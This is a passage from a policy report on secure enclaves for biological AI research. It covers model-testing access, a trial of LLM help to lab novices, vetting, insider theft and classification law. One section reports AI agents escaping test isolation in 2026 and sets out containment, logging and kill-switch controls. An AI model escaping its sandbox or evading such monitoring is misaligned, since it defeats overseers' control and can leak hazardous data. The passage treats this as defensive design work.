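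British testers' access to models depends on voluntary agreements with mostly American companies. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI wrote that month that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's models. In October a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

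### What the unclassified tests show

The best evidence on whether AI helps people in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters. The staff who assessed the work did not know who was in which group.

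The trial's main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and got further through almost every step of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a good deal or slightly hindered.

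So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete them, nearly three times the actual figure. With the numbers they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' habits help explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required careful DNA analysis, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A trained biologist would have used the same models better.

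The models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Computer-based tests suggest that the newer models are considerably better. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Its largest gain was on a test of facts known to only a handful of specialists, where it scored 68%, about nine points more than its predecessor.

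Agents are also improving at practical work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on computer-based biology tasks that used to require experienced people. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the leading models consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented procedures.

SecureBio combines several of its tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. The published results cover models from nine companies over more than three years. Scores have risen clearly with successive generations, although some new models score lower than older ones because they refuse more questions.

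A rising index shows that models are getting better at the tests, but not how much more dangerous a user has become, since the user still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* accepts this and argues that a dangerous biological ability is more likely to emerge gradually than at one clear threshold. A government would therefore need to decide before a test which result would make it act, because otherwise it could always find a reason to wait.

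Classification would not easily close the gap between computer tests and laboratory trials. A trial like Hong and colleagues' needs many novices, and novices rarely have security clearances. Clearing 150 of them for a few weeks' work would be slow, and 150 more people would then know what the government was worried about. Hong and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, an advisory board that included specialists in virology and national security. The board considered the risks of publishing and approved publication.

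### Testing biological AI models

Evo 2's developers left data about human viruses out of its training as a safeguard, so examiners should try to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues did. Biological AI models such as Evo 2 don't hold conversations, so they have no trained refusals for examiners to switch off.

Examiners can check a model's predictions against measurements that were not in its training data. An enclave has an advantage here, since its unpublished results cannot have been used to train a public model. The countermeasures laboratory could set aside some of its results and test how well the model predicts them. It should set aside whole families of viruses rather than random records, because a model can do well on a record just by having been trained on a closely related virus.

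Designs are harder to test, because someone has to make them to find out whether they work. Examiners should not make a dangerous design to test it, and the Biological Weapons Convention limits what a government may do here. They can test harmless stand-ins, like the bacteriophages designed with Evo 1 and Evo 2, and then judge how far the ability would carry over to dangerous designs, though careful scientists could disagree about that judgment.

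Britain has begun to fund work of this sort. It set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab, which is not described as classified, is meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Testing AI agents and biological models separately can miss what they do together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project. A novice who could not operate a protein design model might ask an agent to do it. An enclave should therefore give the agents it tests access to biological models.

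An agent may not need access to a biological AI tool to reproduce it. AISI and SecureBio built ReproBAIT, a test in which an agent reads the paper about a tool and tries to rebuild the tool. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance. AISI points out that if agents can rebuild closed tools from limited public information, restricting access to those tools may not prevent misuse. This is less of a worry for a model trained on secret measurements, because an agent cannot read them in a paper.

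### Trusting a hidden result

Outsiders have little reason to believe a government's announcement that a model passed a secret test unless someone independent has seen the evidence. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. The Trump administration has declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite reaching an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

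AI companies have faced the same problem without formal classification. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out details that could help an attacker. Anthropic (2025) also reported on whether its model might act against its developers' wishes. It showed METR, an independent evaluator, all the text redacted from the public version of that report and published METR's review.

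SecureBio has since reviewed the biological part of an Anthropic risk report with access to non-public material. According to its review, an outside assessor needs all the unpublished data behind the company's conclusion and answers to follow-up questions. The assessor can then publish a verdict without releasing the data, and readers can judge the assessor's record and independence instead of the evidence.

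A review is more convincing when the reviewer explains how it was done. METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the part on risks from automated research and development. It published its original review alongside an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both include an appendix on how METR carried out the review and how the two versions differ.

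The arrangement has weaknesses because companies choose their reviewers and can limit their access or stop using them. A government could have even more control over a reviewer in a classified test, because it can prosecute a cleared reviewer who reveals the results. It could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that the reviewer may always publish one of a few short verdicts, such as "supported", "not supported" or "not enough access to judge".

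The government could also publish more about the test than it usually does. It could run the same models through SecureBio's public tests and report whether the secret test ranked them in the same order. If the rankings matched, outsiders could treat the public scores as a rough guide to the secret ones. The government could also publish the number of runs without revealing anything about the questions. That number matters because a model that passed after 20 runs without a dangerous answer might still give one in seven times.

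## Who would be let in, and how could material get out?

To decide whom to admit, a site could require a security clearance, copy the records check that US law requires for people who handle dangerous pathogens, or use the tiered access that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed for biological AI tools in January 2026. The first two are already in use, though neither was designed for AI models.

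Most sites would do best to combine them. Some people who pass will still make mistakes, and one may mean harm, so the site must also limit what any one person can take out.

### Security clearances

A security clearance investigation examines a person more thoroughly than any other route to access. Investigators may look into an applicant's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and criminal record, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The CIA also gives applicants a polygraph test.

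Getting a clearance is also slow. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US background investigations. Its figures for fiscal year 2026, reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs, show that company employees wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. Of the 243 days, starting the case takes 20, the investigation takes 97, and deciding whether to grant the clearance takes 126.

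Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for the investigation required for a Top Secret clearance, but that figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and all the time before and after the investigation. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that much of the timing data published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. A project manager should allow at least eight months.

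Agencies can grant interim access while a clearance is pending. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim access to Top Secret and compartmented information for some new officials for up to six months. One aide reportedly worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process. An enclave that accepted interim clearances should therefore make them expire automatically.

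US rules generally reserve security clearances for citizens. In exceptional cases, an agency may give a non-citizen limited access to a particular project that needs their expertise. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own and must be sponsored by a government agency or an approved contractor.

The investigation is a poor guide to scientific judgement. It may reveal that an applicant has large gambling debts, but not whether they would recognise a hazardous result if their model produced one. The need-to-know rule requires someone to ask why the applicant should see the data, but that person is often a project leader who is eager for more staff.

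### The check for dangerous pathogens

US laboratories need government permission to hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that officials consider a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Everyone must pass a security risk assessment before getting access to them. This is an electronic records check, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

The applicant submits a form and fingerprints. FBI analysts then search criminal, immigration, terrorism and military records, some of them classified, as the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) explains. They look for specific legal grounds for refusal, including a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge and commitment to a mental institution. Someone who used marijuana in the past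 year can fail even if their state allows it.

The law also bars citizens of countries the United States considers state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Other foreigners can pass only if they are in the United States legally when they apply. An applicant's institution must be registered, and its Responsible Official has to start the application, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*.

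Public figures on the waiting time are old. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) counted applications pending for more than 45 days as a backlog. In November 2003, soon after the checks began, 628 of the 3,855 pending applications were that old. By June 2004, the total pending had fallen to 401. Officials can speed up a check for good reason, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher. An approval lasts up to three years, and someone who moves to another registered institution can usually keep it.

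Very few people fail the FBI's check. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about one in 177. In 2024 it restricted 18, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The figures don't show whether the check deters unsuitable people from applying or fails to detect them.

The check relies on records, so it misses anyone who has not yet done anything that would be recorded. Nobody interviews the applicant's colleagues or asks about debts. Institutions that work with the most dangerous agents must also assess whether their staff are suitable, which partly fills the gap.

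The select agent rules let an unapproved cleaner or repair worker into a laboratory with an approved escort who can stop them reaching the pathogens. A government would have to adapt this rule to protect data, because an escorted visitor may still learn a secret by glancing at a screen. Staff at a computing site would have to clear the screens and lock the sessions before anyone unapproved came in.

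### NTI's four tiers

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out NTI's proposal, which draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop. The proposal starts by sorting tools, rather than people, into four risk levels. The lowest level includes models that predict whether proteins will interact. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory measurements.

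Users must prove more to download a model than to query it on someone else's computer, where the host keeps control of the weights. The requirements also depend on the tool's level.

| Risk of the tool | Who could download the whole model | Who could use it on a host's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identified users with a relevant affiliation and a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
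| 4 (high) | Identified users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

The host might confirm an applicant's affiliation by checking an institutional email address, which could take minutes. It might confirm their reason by looking at a passport or holding a video call, then checking their publications or their employer's line of work. It would confirm their project by asking for evidence such as a grant, or by contacting a colleague who knows the plans. The project check would probably take days or weeks, depending on how quickly the colleague replied.

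NTI's scheme excludes nobody by nationality. It doesn't check for criminal convictions, debts or foreign ties, so a competent scientist with a real grant and bad intentions would pass. Carter and Butchello took their checks from companies that sell synthetic DNA, and note that these companies often ask for more from customers who order hazardous sequences, including signed approval from a biosafety officer. The scheme's top tier is therefore not strict enough to be the only check on people who use the most hazardous data.

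It does have one advantage over the select agent check, because somebody looks at what the applicant plans to do.

### Three applicants

Suppose three people want to join the countermeasures project, which now has an enclave for results that reveal national weaknesses and a trusted research environment (TRE) for everything else.

A scientist from a nuclear weapons laboratory already has a Top Secret clearance, so she won't need another eight-month investigation. Within the Defense Department, officials take about two days on average to accept someone who has already been vetted, but her clearance comes from the Energy Department, so the transfer may take longer. If the site copied the select agent rules, which don't exempt people with clearances, she would also need a separate records check, which she would very likely pass.

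Of the three applicants, the one who has been investigated most thoroughly could have the most trouble with NTI's tiers. Much of her work is secret, so she has few publications, and the colleague who could vouch for her project may not be allowed to describe it.

A university virologist in the United States on a work visa is very unlikely to get a clearance, however good her record. She can pass the select agent check if her university is registered, her visa is valid and her country is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. She can easily qualify for NTI's top tier because she has publications, a grant and a department head who can explain the work. If she returned to her home country, she could still pass NTI's checks, but she could not apply for a new records check from there.

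The third applicant is an engineer at a software company who maintains the training program. To get a clearance, he would need his company to be an approved contractor, and he would have to wait the eight months. The select agent programme has a category for IT staff, but his company has no pathogens and so has no reason to register. He could be checked only through the laboratory, if the laboratory had registered. He has no publications in biology, so under NTI's tiers the host would have to accept his employer's business and a reasonable explanation instead.

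The virologist and the engineer probably don't need access to the enclave. She can help choose and grade questions that contain no secrets, and he can fix most faults by working on an unclassified copy of the system. The best screening for the TRE combines a records check like the FBI's with NTI's project check. Access to the enclave also requires a clearance, and a biologist should help decide who has a need to know.

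### Objections to managed access

Rivera, writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) in 2025, objected that academic developers could not afford managed access. A university group that now posts its model on a public website would have to pay for servers, build a way for users to send questions and maintain it for years, with no extra money or staff. It would also have to judge which strangers to trust, which biologists are not trained to do.

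Carter and Butchello accept much of this. They ask funders to pay for shared platforms so that each group doesn't have to build its own, and they expect few tools to reach the upper two levels. Staff at US national laboratories told them that the labs already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to host even very large models. But a platform run by the US government might put off foreign scientists. One interviewee also said that some researchers might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

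Vetting people once would save money. Rivera praises the "passport" used by All of Us, the American health data programme. Users complete training and pass an exam once, and their institution accepts responsibility for their conduct. They must describe each new project but do not have to reapply for access.

Rivera also objects that nobody has shown today's biological tools to be dangerous enough to justify the inconvenience. He wants the government to work out how someone might misuse them before anyone restricts them. Some evidence suggests that developers are not basing access to their tools on risk. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. The assessment found no relationship between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to get. However, these ratings are expert judgements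 about what a tool might do, and they do not show whether it would help a real attacker.

Rivera is probably right about most existing tools, but his objections are much weaker for a model trained on restricted measurements. The site that holds the measurements already has to pay for computers and vetting, and the model may have abilities that no public tool can match.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is developing an AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to speed up vaccine development. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen support managed access but say that giving responsible users "in any part of the world" the data and tools they need is a key challenge. CEPI discussed this at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, held with the World Health Organization's African office. Participants wanted the people who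 decide which institutions are legitimate to consider local circumstances and answer to a body that users trust.

NTI's proposal, which Carter also co-wrote, makes the point more bluntly. Tests of legitimacy tend to favour scientists at rich, established institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A new public health laboratory may have no website and staff who use personal email addresses. An automatic check would reject them, so people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, a human reviewer and free or cheap access.

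Hosting can also help poorer laboratories, because the host provides the expensive chips and technical skill that scientists would need to run an open model themselves. Managed access can therefore reach more people than open release, provided that reviewers approve them before an outbreak.

None of this gives a scientist in Nairobi access to a classified American enclave, so a government that wants foreign partners to use its models must keep as much as possible in the trusted research environment (TRE).

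### Theft by a state or through a supplier

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security for the weights of advanced models, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 can stop amateurs, and level 2 can stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 the operations those states care about most. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

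A TRE at level 3 should be enough to protect against the small groups that worry Pannu. A site needs level 4 or 5 to protect against a foreign intelligence service, and a classified enclave is the obvious place to provide that.

RAND wrote its security levels for model weights, and some defences work only because weights are large files. One is to limit how much data can leave each day. If the enclave allowed out 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 22 years to remove Evo 2's 81 gigabytes. But a table of 10,000 countermeasure results, at 100 bytes each, takes up one megabyte, a tenth of that daily limit. A person could also memorise the most important line. The site therefore needs to protect its small files mainly by controlling who opens them.

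Disconnecting the enclave from the internet makes remote theft much harder. A state would then have more reason to recruit an insider or tamper with something the site buys.

Suppliers provide the chips, the software, the starting weights and the people who repair the cooling system. A file with the right digital fingerprint may still be unsafe, because someone could have tampered with it at the developer's office before publication. The site should buy from few suppliers, test new software on dummy data and let no supplier connect remotely. Under the select agent programme, the FBI assesses private institutions and the people who own or control them, as well as their scientists. A site could ask for the same information about a software company before relying on its products.

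A supplier can do harm without stealing anything, because faulty or malicious software could make a model's predictions wrong, and the laboratory might then drop a good vaccine. Isolating the network does not prevent this, so the site should check important predictions with separately built software.

### Insiders

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, acting alone, had sent the letters. He was an anthrax researcher who had worked for two decades at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

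No court tested the evidence, and parts of it remain in dispute. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Congressional auditors later criticised the FBI's genetic tests, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and paid a settlement.

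If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was a trusted expert with legitimate access to the laboratory. A panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if anyone had followed it up. Today's select agent check might not catch a similar case, because the law bars people whom a court has committed to an institution, not people who have seen a psychiatrist. But most people with a mental illness are no danger to anyone, and if medical records were searched more widely, staff who feared for their jobs might avoid treatment.

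If the FBI was wrong, a site has a different reason to worry, because investigators can ruin an innocent scientist's career while the culprit goes free. Reliable logs of who opened what would protect honest staff as well as the data.

Vetting has improved since 2001. Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but they now run automated checks continuously. The FBI also monitors people approved to work with select agents and gets a notice when one is arrested. But a researcher with a grievance may never be arrested, and officials must still act on the warnings they get. Continuous vetting cases that needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Employers complain that they don't know how long these cases will take. In the meantime, some innocent people can't change jobs, while some who pose a risk keep working.

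The simplest protection is to admit fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal something in any given year. If users act independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 18% with 200 users (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and about 5% with 50.

The site should also make sure that no one can steal material alone. One employee could prepare a file for export, a second could approve it, and a third, who reports to neither, could read the logs. System administrators need particular attention because they can often change permissions and records. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders can bypass the checks and monitoring that developers build around a model.

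### Mistakes and permitted outputs

Honest mistakes will probably cause more leaks than spying. A tired scientist may attach the wrong spreadsheet or mislabel a secret file, or a reviewer may approve a chart without noticing that the data behind it are embedded in the document. The site can reduce such mistakes by exporting only simple file types, holding every file for a day and having two people check it. These rules are tedious, so managers need to make the approved route quick enough that staff aren't tempted to bypass it.

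Mistakes should be reported quickly, because a recipient who has not yet opened a file can still delete it. Select agent laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and government inspectors run confidential lines for reporting security problems. An enclave should have similar rules and treat prompt confessions leniently, because an employee who expects prosecution for an honest mistake has a strong reason to keep quiet.

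Material can also leave with permission. The site may decide to release a model's weights, and it will certainly release some of the model's answers. Someone could collect enough answers to reconstruct the data or imitate the model. Carter and Butchello suggest watching the number and pattern of each user's questions and checking heavy users again. That would miss five colleagues who split the questions equally. The site should therefore set a limit for each project as well as each person, and its reviewers should be able to search everything the project has taken out.

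A licence can forbid users to pass a model on, and Carter and Butchello recommend such licences for tools at the upper two levels. The site can sue someone who breaks the licence, but that won't recover the model.

### AI agents as users

An AI agent that opens files, runs programs and writes results is a user of the system. No form of vetting applies to it, because vetting examines things an agent does not have, such as citizenship, debts and past employment. Its developer can describe how it behaved in tests, but it may behave differently at the site, where it will have different data and tools.

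An AI agent should have its own account, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. It should never have more access than that person has, and usually less. For example, a scientist may be allowed to read the results of three projects, but an agent working on one of them needs only that project's results. The site should clear the agent's memory between projects, because the agent could otherwise carry information between compartments without anyone intending it.

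In 2026, AI agents at several companies reached systems outside their test environments after the isolation failed. A site should therefore not rely on a supplier's assurance that an environment is sealed. Before any sensitive data arrive, an independent team should test the boundary using dummy data and the same agent, tools and permissions that the project will use. The team should repeat the test whenever the agent, the software or the network changes.

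Even if an agent never escapes in 299 trials, its escape rate could still be just under 1%. At that rate, a busy laboratory that ran 1,000 jobs a year would have about ten escapes. The boundary must therefore hold even when an agent tries to cross it. This requires equipment that the agent cannot reconfigure and no physical connection to an outside network. A person should approve every export, and the logs should be kept on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter.

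Someone must also be able to stop an agent at any hour without waiting for managers' approval, because the delay would weaken the protection. The site should rehearse this.

CEPI is considering using another agent to oversee its vaccine platform and flag risks as they arise. This agent could read far more logs than a person could, but it would need read access to nearly everything on the system, making it the most dangerous account for an attacker to take over. It should be able to read and raise an alarm, but not to change permissions or release files. If a supplier cannot demonstrate these controls for its agent, the site should restrict the agent to public data, outside the enclave.

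## What may be made secret, and what does secrecy cost research?

US law lets the government classify biological information only if it owns, produces or controls that information, however dangerous the information is. The government may therefore be unable to classify a private laboratory's most hazardous data. When it can classify information, it has to weigh what an attacker might learn from publication against what doctors and other scientists would lose if the information were kept secret.

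### The rules for government secrets

The Obama administration's 2009 executive order is still the basis for classifying most US secrets. Presidents set nearly all classification rules by executive order, and nuclear weapons information is the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026).

An official may classify information only if it belongs to one of the order's categories. Those relevant to biology include scientific matters relating to national security, weaknesses in the country's defences, and weapons of mass destruction. Officials who seriously doubt the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. They may not use secrecy to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

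The 2009 order also bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A 1982 White House order contained the same ban. The 2009 order does not define "clearly related", so a virologist and an intelligence officer might disagree about whether a study of how a virus enters cells is basic biology or a weapons question.

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189, further protects federally funded research. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under this policy, issued by President Reagan, the products of such research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency should classify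 the work, and should consider doing so before awarding the grant.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon after the directive was issued of a loophole in it and its covering memorandum. The directive also allows any restrictions that statutes impose, notably those in export control law. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that research is generally exempt from export controls on dual-use technology if scientists intend to publish it and accept no restrictions on it.

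A university that uses a trusted research environment (TRE) could lose the exemption if it let an official veto its papers in return for access to the data. It might then need an export licence before a foreign student in its own laboratory could join the project.

Agencies can also restrict unclassified research through its funding. In August 2026 the Defense Department gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). Congress had already barred the department from funding fundamental research done with any institution on a restricted list, unless an official grants a waiver. The list now includes 130 institutions, most of them Chinese.

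### Why biology has no "born secret" rule

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. This information, called Restricted Data, concerns the design of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. It stays secret until the government declassifies it. No official has to identify the likely damage first or set an expiry date, and the 2009 order leaves Restricted Data to the Act.

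The government has claimed that the Act applies even to information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

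Biology has no equivalent law. Congress could write one, but it would probably work badly. Few organisations can make plutonium, and governments closely control those that do, whereas hospitals and universities worldwide study viruses. A law broad enough to cover every finding that could help someone make a biological weapon would also cover much vaccine research.

### Applying the law to five items

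If a drug company creates a hazardous dataset through experiments it paid for itself, the government cannot classify the data, because the government did not commission the work and does not own or control the data. It could classify the results if the company had done the work under a government contract. The National Academies note that companies do not have to deposit privately funded data of this kind in national repositories and are responsible for securing it.

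The law is less clear if the company lends a copy to the hypothetical countermeasures laboratory. An agency could classify its own analysis of the data. It might also claim control over the copy, but this would achieve little while the company could still publish the original. Private inventors are generally free from such controls, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep a privately funded invention secret.

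It is harder to determine whether the government can classify a university result paid for by a federal grant. Under the order, a grant holder who believes a result deserves classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. But the order does not specify whether an ordinary grant gives the government enough control over the result to classify it. The terms of the grant may settle this. If they don't, the agency would have a weak case, and it would still have to show that the research was clearly related to national security.

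The law on model weights is the least settled. The order treats recorded information in any medium as a document, so it covers a file of weights. Derivative classification applies to "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. If a model has memorised secret records, its weights plainly incorporate them. The weights arguably also incorporate classified information if the model has learned a secret pattern, such as a stockpiled drug's failure rate, without memorising any one record.

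But if examiners find neither secret records nor secret patterns in the model, the laboratory could argue that the weights are new information rather than old information in a new form. The order does not mention AI models, and no published ruling appears to settle the question. An official who classifies something for the first time must resolve serious doubts in favour of openness, but a scientist who derives something from classified sources must respect officials' earlier decisions about those sources, and so has a strong reason to be cautious.

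The scientist must also list the sources and apply the longest period of secrecy among them. If the laboratory trained a model on 10,000 secret files and one of them had to stay secret for 25 years, the model's weights would also have to stay secret for 25 years.

The laboratory could avoid some of these problems by asking an official with the authority to classify information to decide, before training starts, whether the weights will be classified. It could also use a fine-tuning method that leaves the public model unchanged and stores what is learned in a small separate file. Only that file would need protection, just as officials can put the secret part of a report in a classified addendum.

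The law is simple when an output restates secret data. An answer that gives a drug's failure rate from the laboratory's classified tests is classified too, even if nobody has marked it. The difficulty is the number of outputs. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls the agencies' data poor and inconsistent, and says that new technologies on classified networks have since caused an explosion of derivative decisions. If the laboratory's software marked every answer at the highest level in the training data, it would classify many harmless predictions.

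Finally, suppose an independent university calculates the same failure rate using public data and its own money. The government does not own or control that result, so the university can publish it. The laboratory's version would still be classified until an official declassified it. Even a leak of identical information does not automatically declassify the original. The laboratory's scientists might therefore be unable to tell their colleagues whether the published figure was right. The university would have a weaker claim to publish if it had used a federal grant, or if one of its scientists had learned the figure while holding a clearance.

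### How publication and secrecy can each help an attacker

A publication can save an attacker time by explaining a method or showing which approaches fail. Merely announcing that something is possible can also help an attacker, who then has less reason to give up. Keeping information in compartments reduces the danger, and the National Academies argue that it makes attacks easier to stop because it prevents anyone from assembling the sensitive pieces.

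Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A biologist today could draw a similar conclusion if a productive research group suddenly stopped publishing on one subject.

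A list of restricted subjects is even more revealing. Suppose 1,000 lines of research look equally promising to an attacker, but only one would succeed. An attacker trying them in random order would need about 500 attempts on average to find it. If someone leaked a list of 20 restricted subjects that included the right one, the average would fall to about ten. Officials could make the list less useful to the attacker by extending it to 200 subjects, which would raise the average to about 100, but they would then be restricting 199 harmless lines of research instead of 19.

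Agencies write classification guides that state which facts on a subject are secret, and a guide to pathogen research could itself help an attacker. Public rules should therefore describe broad types of data, as the Biosecurity Data Levels do, and officials should protect any detailed list. The order lets officials leave the reason for classification off a label if stating it would reveal another secret. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified.

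Leaked test questions would also reveal what worries the examiners, so an enclave could store the answers separately and mix in harmless questions of similar difficulty. A thief who got only the questions would then have to work out which ones reflected real concerns.

Test results have the same problem. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a classified cyber benchmark in June 2026 to determine which AI models qualify for voluntary government review. If a government did this for biology, publishing the list of qualifying models would show attackers which ones to target. If it kept the list secret, a university running one of those models would not know to guard it more carefully.

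### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over publishing hazardous biology concerned H5N1 bird flu. By 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had shown in the laboratory that altered forms of the virus could spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both groups. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the groups submitted papers to Science and Nature.

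In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. US officials said they would find a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but they had no system ready.

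In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting, mostly of flu experts, to discuss the two papers. The participants preferred to delay both and then publish them in full. They doubted that anyone could quickly set up a workable system for sharing the details privately.

The board reconsidered in March, after the authors had revised their papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Most members now thought that the details would not immediately enable misuse. They had also heard new evidence that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they worried that withholding the findings would damage international cooperation. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome. The journals published both papers in full by the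 end of June.

The board's reversal shows how hard it is to restrict research at the end of a project. By December, a conference audience had heard Fouchier's main finding, and editors and reviewers had the drafts. Months of news coverage then publicized which experiments the board considered dangerous. The reversal does not prove that the board's original advice was wrong, because both the papers and the evidence had changed.

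Classification would not have easily solved this. One of the groups worked in the Netherlands, where a US secrecy order has little force. Also, under Directive 189, agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify research before they fund it. The Dutch government instead used export controls and made Fouchier get a licence before he sent his revised paper to Science.

The board's compromise might have worked better if a TRE had already existed. Approved virologists and health officials could have read the full methods there while the journals published the conclusions. A government that wants this option should set up a TRE and decide who may use it before the next disputed paper arrives.

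### What secrecy costs

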